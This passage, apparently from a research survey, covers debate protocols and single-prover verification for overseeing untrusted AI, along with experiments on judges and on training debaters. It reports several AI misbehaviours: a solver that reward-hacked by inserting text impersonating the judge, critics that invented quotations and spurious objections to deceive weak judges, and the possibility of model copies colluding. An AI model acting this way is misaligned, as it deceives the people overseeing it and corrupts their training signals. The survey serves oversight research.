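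The larger limitation is that Alice has to write everything out. For a large software change, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be infeasible even for a powerful model, because a computation that is short in a form the AI can follow may become far too long when broken into steps a person can judge. The debaters then have to explore only part of the long version, using the short version as a guide. This means returning to recursive debate, which has the problem of obfuscation.

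The protocol also assumes that both models can accurately predict human judgement on any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that this overestimates the models' power, and ask whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

### Prover-estimator debate: ask for odds, not for the flaw

An honest Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because the rules require him to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Alice, the *prover*, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to find a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

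Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which would have to be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. Bob considers each equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice then picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, and a judge checks it. If the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, she gains 0.1, the difference between 0.9 and 1. If it is false, she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero. She can come out ahead on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the mistake is, which she doesn't in an obfuscated argument.

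The full game has several levels, with a payoff at each. Every payment to Alice comes from Bob.

- At the start, Alice answers the main question and Bob gives his own probability for "yes". A trusted random draw turns his probability into a yes or no, and Alice receives a small payment if it matches her answer.
- At each later level, Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She splits the claim, and Bob gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims. If those imply a different probability for the claim itself, Alice gains from the difference if she named the right direction, and loses if she named the wrong one.
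- She then picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with Bob's probability for it.
- At the bottom, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that judgement and whether she named the right direction.

For example, suppose Bob gave a claim a 90% chance, but the probabilities he gave for its parts imply only 60%. If Alice had said 90% was too high, she gains on average 0.3 times the stakes for that level. The stakes rise at every level so that an honest Alice who catches Bob in an inconsistency recovers more than she lost at earlier levels.

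Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice might use, some strategy for Bob produces probabilities that she can't tell apart from the truth on average. Bob's strategy runs Alice's many times, so it needs more computation than hers, though not vastly more if she splits each claim into only a few parts. The amount of computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per split, because Bob has to consider every combination of answers. With ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, and with 99 it is about 10⁸⁹. The proof builds Bob's strategy by gradient descent, a method of improving an answer in small steps, but nobody could run that procedure because it requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable strategy of limited size exists, so whether training would find it is an empirical question.

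This arrangement can put an honest Alice at a disadvantage. Suppose all ten of her subclaims are true, but a dishonest Bob says that exactly one is false. He casts only a little doubt on each, but together these doubts defeat her claim. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if flipping each subclaim with probability at most ε flips the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The flips may be coordinated in any way, as Bob's were. If the conclusion needs all q subclaims to be true, and they are, ρ equals q. If it needs only a majority, and two thirds of the subclaims are true, ρ is about 4 however many there are.

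An argument with five levels of ten-way splits shows what goes wrong without stability. Suppose the designers set ρ to 4, but each conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims and the real value of ρ is 10. Bob says that the true main claim is certainly false and spreads his doubt evenly at every split, so by the bottom level his doubt about each subclaim is only one in 100,000. Alice catches that error and earns 0.00001, which is less than the 1/4⁶, or about 0.00024, she would have earned against an honest Bob, so her true argument looks like a false one.

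Alice needs stability to win with a true claim, but Bob doesn't need it to defeat a false one. If the designers misjudge how stable arguments are, the protocol rejects good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. That is the better way for a safety method to fail, but the stability requirement excludes any long chain in which every link matters, as in most mathematical proofs.

The guarantee holds on average over the questions used in training. Up to a small error, Alice's expected payoff against a well-chosen Bob is at most 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, where d is the number of levels. An honest Alice with stable arguments that she fully understands gets at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on almost every question. Trainers can therefore tell from her average payoff whether training has worked, but they can't conclude from a single debate that its answer is right.

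The guarantee also applies to a particular outcome of the game, called a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. One player commits to a strategy, the other responds as well as possible, and the first player's choice is the best available given that response. Alice must be the one to commit, since Bob's strategy is designed to respond to hers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

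At such an equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided that, on nearly all of them, she has a stable argument and fully understands it. Each of these two requirements may fail on only a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions. Guaranteeing more than 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and five levels requires ε = 0.01, so each requirement may fail on only about 2.4 questions in a million. This seems very demanding for work as messy as code review or social science, even if the bound is pessimistic.

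An earlier preprint defined the stability condition in terms of conditional probabilities, so its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave other problems open, including how to stop debaters from hiding information in the subclaims.

### Checking at random where it matters

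*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Jiawei Li, Brown-Cohen and two colleagues, presents a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Bob now checks whether Alice's argument depends too heavily on a few subclaims, rather than estimating probabilities. If the argument doesn't, he picks a subclaim at random.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on some question, meaning at least 50, are correct and support her conclusion. She lists the papers that she says qualify. If she lists 66 and her claim is false, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of her entries are false. If Bob picks an entry at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a false one. He doesn't need to know which entries are false, so Alice gains nothing by making them hard to find.

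If Alice lists only 50, a single false entry is enough to overturn her majority. Bob's chance of finding it may be as low as one in 50, and to be sure he would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can instead show that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses immediately.

| Papers Alice lists, out of 99 | Fewest false entries if her conclusion is false | Bob's chance of picking a false one is at least | Sensitivity (ρ) |
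|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is the *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if flipping Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. With 66 papers listed, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

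Bob also uses the weights to choose a subclaim, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers must form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks one of her false answers with probability at least 1/ρ. This works for any agreed rule that combines the subclaims into a conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity equals the stability parameter in prover-estimator debate, although their definitions look different.

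The debate repeats the procedure at each level:

1. Alice splits the current claim and gives a yes or no for every subclaim. Her answers must lead to the conclusion she has claimed, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Bob picks a subclaim at random using the weights, and Alice has to defend her answer to it.
4. At the bottom level, a person judges the one remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer was right.

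If Alice's first answer is false, she loses with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With a limit of 4 and five levels, that is 1/4⁵, or one in 1,024. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, there are 99⁵ subclaims at the bottom, or about 9.5 billion, but about 4,700 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would catch a false answer with 99% probability. Repetition doesn't hurt an honest Alice if she knows the answers and has arguments within the limit, because she never loses a debate.

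Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with a single human judgement if people's answers were consistent, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion subclaims. The new protocol uses more human judgement but much less computation by the debaters.

It also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, because they hold in the worst case. If Alice's answer to any individual question is wrong, enough repetitions will expose her, whatever she does. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both players, meaning that neither can do better by playing differently, whatever the other does. Bob's way of choosing is fixed in advance, so nobody has to train him to anticipate Alice's strategy. Li and his colleagues expect this to make training more stable and tractable, though they prove theorems and don't test it on models.

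The protocol still can't help when the evidence is finely balanced. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, an honest Alice who says so loses because her argument is too sensitive: changing one paper would reverse the result. She would lose for the same reason if she claimed the opposite. She needs a different argument, and there may not be one. Li and his colleagues regard the restriction as natural because, in their view, one should distrust an argument that relies on imprecise judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong.

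### Why a better protocol needs more than questions and answers

Raising the limit allows more arguments, but the number of debates grows as ρᵈ. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no protocol can avoid this growth, even by having Bob question Alice more shrewdly, as long as the parties can learn about human judgement only by asking for it.

To favour the checking side, the proof treats Bob and the judge as one honest checker who sees the whole tree of subclaims at once, can talk to Alice without limit, and can ask the human-judgement oracle m questions, choosing each based on earlier answers. Bob's predictions of what people would say count towards m. Suppose that every split in the tree has sensitivity at least ρ and that each subclaim at the bottom depends on a different question.

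When sensitivity is high, many sets of bottom-level answers would each reverse the main conclusion if they changed. These sets are spread out so widely that, however the checker distributes m questions, there is always one that it has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of asking about. In a second world where people give the opposite answers on exactly that set and the same answers on everything else, the correct conclusion is reversed, but Alice can say the same things as before. Unless the checker happens to ask about one of the changed answers, it gives the same verdict in both worlds and is wrong in one of them. Chang and colleagues ruled out general one-prover protocols in much the same way.

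To be right at least 90% of the time in both worlds, the checker needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 820, the same order of magnitude as the number the protocol uses. The lower bound applies to each tree separately, not only to a few unusually hard cases. Splitting the same claim in a less sensitive way would reduce the number of questions, but no protocol can do substantially better on a given tree.

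The argument treats human judgement as a black box, so the answers to some questions can change without affecting the answers to others. All earlier theory on debate makes this assumption, so further progress on sensitive arguments requires relaxing it. The proof of IP = PSPACE avoids it by using the code of the computation, but doing the same for a person would mean reading the code of human judgement, which Li and his colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough. One candidate might be that people's answers to related questions tend to agree, so that changing one answer would affect others. Some one-prover protocols already assume that the oracle has a special algebraic structure, while others require robust computation, a condition closely related to low sensitivity.

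To get round the limit, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and debate only the rest. This helps because exact reasoning tends to be sensitive to every step, and a computer can check each one. It helps less with the legal contract that motivated much of the theory, because only people can judge its clauses. If the contract has 1,000 clauses that must all be right, the sensitivity is 1,000, and random checking saves no work. Doubly-efficient debate can still handle it if Bob reads every clause.

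## Does debate help the people and models who judge it?

The theorems about debate assume that both debaters play well under strict rules. Most experiments only test whether a judge who has followed a debate picks the right answer more often than one who hasn't. The debaters in these experiments usually argue in free-form prose rather than splitting claims into subclaims, estimating probabilities or picking steps at random, as the protocols covered by the theorems require.

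### Arguing about a story the judge hasn't read

In the standard test, the debaters know something the judge doesn't. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a version in which the debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. The judge chooses between two answers to a question about the story. Each debater defends one answer and can quote passages, which the judge knows are genuine. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

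Researchers compare how well the judge does after a debate with how well the judge does alone and with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a model learns to make its answer sound good and nobody argues the other side. Comparing debate with consultancy can make debate look better than it is, because the consultant sometimes has to defend an answer it would never have given. Some later studies therefore use *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for its own answer.

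Early results were mixed, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate such stories for one or two turns, and the judges' accuracy did not improve significantly. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models helped both people and weaker models judge more accurately, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness improved the results further.

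Some of this gain probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate's advantage shrank when the judge could also read the story. A debater who quotes the right paragraph saves the judge from searching for it, which would be useful with hundreds of pages of company records. But this doesn't show that debate would help a judge who has all the material and still can't work out the answer.

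### When the judge can see everything

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and an earlier group of co-authors had weak models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate did better than consultancy, but Hammond and Adam-Day note that it had only a limited advantage over the judge working alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model. Kenton and his co-authors suggested that this was because the debaters had no training in debate, and because judge models are trained mostly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them.

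In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal looked more closely at when debate helps. In their protocol, a proposer writes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend a position it considers false. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

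The table's last column shows how much the judge's score changed compared with open consultancy. The score is *macro-F1*, which averages how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Debater (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Change in score, in percentage points |
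|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

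The top two pairs have almost the same gap in problem-solving ability, about nine points, yet debate helped only one of them. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing, where judges checked solutions much less often once there was a critic.

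Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. These false approvals fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while rejections of correct solutions stayed about the same. Reducing false approvals is more useful for training than reducing false rejections, because a false approval rewards the model for a wrong answer. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference.

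Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A later version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics problems and found that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) similarly found that judges do better in debates as their general ability rises. But the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could agree with a correct solution, and nobody had trained it to win. The experiments measured the value of a second opinion, which is likely to be higher when whoever gives it has no reason to mislead.

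### People who start with the wrong answer

Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might already believe the false claim before the debate begins. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues studied this problem using contested factual claims. They used both people and language models as judges, and separated judges who started with mainstream views from those who started as sceptics. They found debate more effective than consultancy.

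*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of tests with 507 people. The debates covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for an assigned statement, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words. In the main condition, each person said which statement they believed, read one debate, and answered again. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

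The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase. In the consultancy group it fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, which makes the two results harder to compare. If the debate had only confused people into answering at random, their accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%. The percentages are also consistent with a group of only about 92 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points around the final figure. Debate probably corrected some mistakes, but the judges may still have done little better than chance.

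Combining several judges' answers worked better than taking them individually. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Stated confidence was also informative on its own. About 28% of judgements had a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and three quarters of those were right.

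The results for model judges varied widely. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so debate had little to add. When the researchers told judges to start from a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%.

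Carro and colleagues also had model judges discuss a debate in panels of three. When all three were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was the only one with the right answer switched 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer switched 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Carro and colleagues suggest that the first result could challenge the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. It is weak evidence against that claim, since the judges were discussing the answer among themselves, and copies given a false belief may have held on to it more firmly.

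This was free-form debate, and the researchers assigned the sides. In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers, which is supposed to reward honesty. An experiment with assigned sides can test whether judges recognise the truth, but not whether debaters would choose to argue for it.

### Training the debaters to win

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train models, so it matters how debaters behave after being repeatedly rewarded for winning. An early attempt at such training at Anthropic, reported in 2023, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to succeed, by training a model to debate itself on the hidden-story task. As the debaters improved, they used more quotations and judges became more accurate. Training consultants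 to be more convincing did not make judges more accurate.

These debaters still argued for assigned answers. Kenton and colleagues instead trained a model to find its own answers, and studied *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit mistakes in how it is rewarded. Their experiment used competition-style mathematics problems:

1. Alice writes a solution.
2. Bob, the same model in another role, writes a critique of it.
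3. A weaker model, which stays fixed throughout training, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. With six votes out of eight, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained Alice with the same judge but without Bob. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy eventually fell. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

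With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her directly for correct answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training with the weak judge alone and training with a perfect one. The two-point gain is small, and it comes from only four training runs with Bob and three without. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more, because on tasks with no answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

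But Bob did not become honest. In early runs his critiques grew longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting him to between 50 and 150 words stopped this, but also kept him from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. The team had also instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, because he was rewarded only when Alice lost.

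When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, and she became nearly as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, but their critics had not learned to bluff. Rebuttals may matter more once training has taught a critic to exploit the judge.

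Another test by Kenton and colleagues bears directly on whether lies are harder to sustain than to refute. They kept Alice fixed and used the answer key to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth. Bob improved slowly, although a separate run showed that the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Being able to identify a wrong solution was therefore not enough to persuade the judge. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or that the judge too rarely changed its verdict.

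Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by other researchers on easier mathematics problems. The solutions improved there too, but the judge became less reliable because the critic learned to deceive it with spurious objections.

### Does the critic need training too?

If competition makes debate work, training the critic should matter. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this without changing any model's weights. For each of 28 questions in coding, abstract puzzles and formal mathematics, the researchers generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. They imitated a better-trained proposer by selecting the solutions that the judge rated most highly, and a better-trained critic by selecting the critiques that most lowered the judge's rating.

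On the coding problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but choosing the most damaging critiques gave no detectable further improvement.

Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. In preliminary runs, a critic that stayed fixed while Alice trained worked no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to train both. The results may differ because selecting among 50 ready-made solutions applies much less pressure than a full training run, and can't teach a model a trick that works on every question. Kenton and colleagues saw signs that such tricks carry over easily to new problems. When they trained on fewer problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over better than skill at mathematics did. A fixed critic may therefore cope with a proposer only until the proposer learns these tricks. Arcadia Alignment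 also says that its result may not hold for harder questions or stronger optimisation.

### Few experiments test a protocol that has a proof

No soundness theorem applies to the protocols described so far. Kenton and colleagues' protocol is fairly close to the original debate game, since Alice chooses her answer and the two players have opposed rewards. But Bob criticises the whole solution in prose, and the judge must decide whether the final answer is right. If Alice's reasoning contains a flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to check whether her answer is still correct. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the judge only has to assess one small subclaim at the end. So neither Bob's success at bluffing nor Alice's improvement tests the theorems.

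In *When Debate Fails*, Hannah Guan and Charles Hou ran what they describe as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate, one of the protocols that has a proof. They used reinforcement learning to train language models in the protocol on reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. The proof left open whether training would find a good strategy for the estimator, and this early evidence is discouraging.

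Most of the experiments therefore test whether judges learn from the arguments. To test soundness, researchers would have to train a debater to win with false answers against an opponent that keeps adapting, until neither could do better by changing strategy. They would then count how many false answers the judge accepts. The MNIST experiment came close to perfect play, but its debaters revealed pixels instead of making arguments.

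Kenton and colleagues made two partial checks of this kind. In the first, they had Alice and Bob play against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Bob seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and Alice at about 40%, with no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. This suggests that training had settled, but a very different strategy might still have beaten either player. In the second, they instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did at first, but training taught her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. They call this a relatively mild test, because an instruction is probably easier to train away than a habit of deception a model has learned for itself.

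## Can one untrusted prover be checked without an opponent?

Debate relies on a second model to expose the first one's false claims. Chen and colleagues object that this requires two equally capable models with a real incentive to oppose each other, and that one must be truthful. They worry most about the last requirement, because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in a given setting. Guan and colleagues add that scalable oversight matters most when developers don't know whether they can trust any model. Both teams therefore look for ways to check a single untrusted prover.

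### Does debate assume that somebody is honest?

Supporters of debate can reply that honesty is meant to follow from the game's incentives rather than being assumed. The game is zero-sum, so a debater that wants to win should expose its opponent's false claims. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides. A trusted program could presumably take Bob's place in that protocol, since he only does a calculation and picks a subclaim at random.

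This reply still assumes that the debaters want to win every debate and that training teaches them the winning strategy. Two copies of one model might share a goal outside the game, such as getting a particular false answer accepted, and cover for each other. Training can also teach the wrong strategy, as when Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to invent quotations for a weak judge. Most debate protocols also need an opponent capable enough to find the flaw. A sound single-prover protocol doesn't need these assumptions, because its guarantee covers every prover, including one that is trying to deceive the verifier.

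### When the output depends on every answer

In a *succinct argument*, checking the proof takes far less work than doing the computation itself. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no succinct argument can work for every computation that queries an oracle with random answers. This holds even if the verifier only needs protection from provers with limited computing power, whereas an earlier result by Chang and colleagues was about provers with unlimited power.

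Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to computations whose output depends on every oracle answer. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if the client accepts all 1,000 clauses, and she would reject only clause 613. As in Chang and colleagues' argument, a prover that lies about this one answer and is otherwise honest will be caught only if the verifier asks her about that clause. If the verifier asks about 100 clauses at random, it has a 10% chance of catching the lie, and it would have to ask about 990 to raise that chance to 99%. Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help, because this lie takes no more computation than the truth.

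The impossibility depends on the oracle as well as the computation. Barbara and colleagues note that succinct arguments exist for some other kinds of oracle. A protocol designer can therefore restrict the computation or the oracle, and Chen and colleagues try both.

### Spot checks on a robust computation

A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose ε is 1% and the prover writes down every oracle answer that it used. If its output is false, more than 1% of those answers must be wrong. One random check then misses the wrong answers with a probability below 0.99, and 459 independent checks miss them all with a probability below

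0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0099,

which is just under 1%. The number of checks is the same whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten billion. It depends only on ε: 44 checks are enough if the computation is 10%-robust, and 4,603 if it is 0.1%-robust.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* excludes highly sensitive arguments for the same reason. A majority vote with a clear margin, such as 66 papers out of 99, easily meets the requirement.

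Chen and colleagues also suggest making tasks robust by adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but it may not protect against a liar who chooses which answers to change. If one person judges each of the contract's 1,000 clauses, changing one answer (0.1%) can reverse the result. If five people judge each clause, changing three of the 5,000 answers (0.06%) can reverse it, so redundancy makes this computation slightly less robust by the formal definition. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn the idea into a general theory.

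### Holding the prover to one list

Random checks work only if the prover commits to its list of questions and answers before the checks begin. Otherwise it could use false answers to reach its output and then give true answers to whichever questions the verifier checks. The verifier must also confirm, without reading the whole list, that the list contains the questions that arise in the computation and that the answers lead to the claimed output.

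The simplest of Chen and colleagues' protocols for robust computations uses cryptography:

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every oracle question with its answer. It hashes each entry to a short code, hashes those codes together in pairs, and continues until one code remains. It sends this final code to the verifier.
2. Using a succinct argument that Joe Kilian published in 1992, the prover shows that it knows a list that matches the final code and leads the computation to the claimed output.
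3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, which is 200 if ε is 1%. The prover reveals each entry, along with the codes needed to recompute the final code from it. For a billion entries, that takes about 30 codes per entry.
4. The verifier checks that the codes match and puts the 200 questions to the oracle. It rejects if any answer differs.

The prover could reveal an entry other than the one it hashed only by finding two inputs with the same hash, which should be infeasible with a good hash function. The protocol is therefore computationally sound. The theorem guarantees only that a single run accepts a false claim at most half the time, so the verifier needs to repeat the protocol.

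Two other protocols use no cryptography and are statistically sound. They rely on an *interactive proof of proximity*, which lets a verifier read a few entries of a long list and reject if the list is far from every valid one. If the computation fixes all its questions to the oracle in advance, the verifier uses this proof to check that the list of answers leads to the claimed output. At the end, the verifier names the entries it needs, and the prover sends them. The verifier checks these answers with the oracle, and the prover gives a second interactive proof that the computation asks those questions. This second proof can use classical algebraic techniques because working out the questions doesn't involve the oracle. Each entry has only one correct value, so the prover can't change it to suit the verifier's choice.

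Many computations are *adaptive*, meaning that later questions depend on earlier answers. In a literature review, for example, one might first ask which papers are relevant and then ask about their methods. To check a second-stage question, the verifier has to know the first-stage answers. Another proof of proximity would show only that the question follows from some list close to the true first-stage list. Many lists are that close, and the prover could choose among them after learning which entries the verifier wants.

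Chen and colleagues solve this with checksums. At the start, the prover sends a checksum for each stage, which is a short summary of that stage's list, designed so that no two lists close to the true one have the same checksum. For example, suppose the prover can change at most one answer. The sum of the positions of all the "yes" answers then works as a checksum, because changing the third answer shifts the sum by 3 and changing the seventh shifts it by 7. At most one list is both close to the true one and consistent with the checksum, so the prover can't choose between lists. The verifier then works from the last stage back to the first, using one proof of proximity per stage.

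These two protocols reduce the human judgement needed but can require a lot of computation from the verifier. The checksums have to be long enough to cover every error that robustness allows, which is ten million errors for a billion answers at 1%. The verifier's time also grows with the depth of the computation, the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. The verifier can reduce its work by assuming less robustness than the computation has, but then has to ask the oracle more questions.

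### An oracle that answers questions nobody would ask

The fourth protocol doesn't need the computation to be robust. It requires instead that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, as the formula did in the sum-check protocol. It works roughly as follows:

1. The prover builds a polynomial G whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the questions, written as numbers. It builds a second polynomial F whose value at every point z is the oracle's answer to G(z).
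2. It commits to both polynomials cryptographically, and proves that the computation reaches the claimed output with these questions and answers.
3. The verifier picks a random number u, and the prover reveals G(u) and F(u).
4. The verifier asks the oracle a single question, G(u), and accepts if the answer is F(u).

As in the sum-check protocol, a wrong polynomial can agree with the correct one at only a limited number of points. For a computation with a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, the two agree at no more than 100 million points. If the verifier picks u from 2¹²⁸ numbers, its chance of picking one of those points is below one in 10³⁰.

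However, a person can't be the oracle, because G(u), like the random points in the sum-check protocol, is usually not a meaningful question. A database could be the oracle, because there is a standard way to extend any database to a low-degree polynomial. But somebody trusted would have to answer queries to the extended version, and calculating one answer may require reading the whole database. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

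### Restoring the prover to a saved state

The verifier needs hashes and checksums because the prover remembers earlier questions. Developers who run an AI model on their own machines can remove that memory by saving the model's state, asking a question, and then restoring the saved state. Guan and colleagues call a protocol that uses this ability a *rewindable interactive proof*. Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination between copies of a debater uses a similar property of AI models, but a rewindable proof involves no opponent.

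1. The prover runs the computation and records every intermediate value, including the oracle's answers. It stretches this record with an error-correcting code, so that any two different records end up differing in many places. It keeps the encoded record and sends nothing.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state.
3. Whenever the verifier wants to read a symbol of the record, it restores the saved state and asks for that symbol. In this way it checks that the record is close to a valid one ending in the claimed output. (The prover produces further encoded messages along the way, which the verifier reads in the same way.)
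4. The verifier picks oracle questions at random, recovers the questions and answers from the record with the prover's help, and puts the questions to the oracle. For an error of one in three and ε of 1%, it needs 180 of them.

A dishonest prover can make up any symbol, but its reply can depend only on the saved state and the position requested. It therefore gives the same reply whether the verifier is checking the output or comparing an answer with the oracle, as if it were reading from a list fixed in advance. The saved state must include the model's source of random numbers, or the replies could vary.

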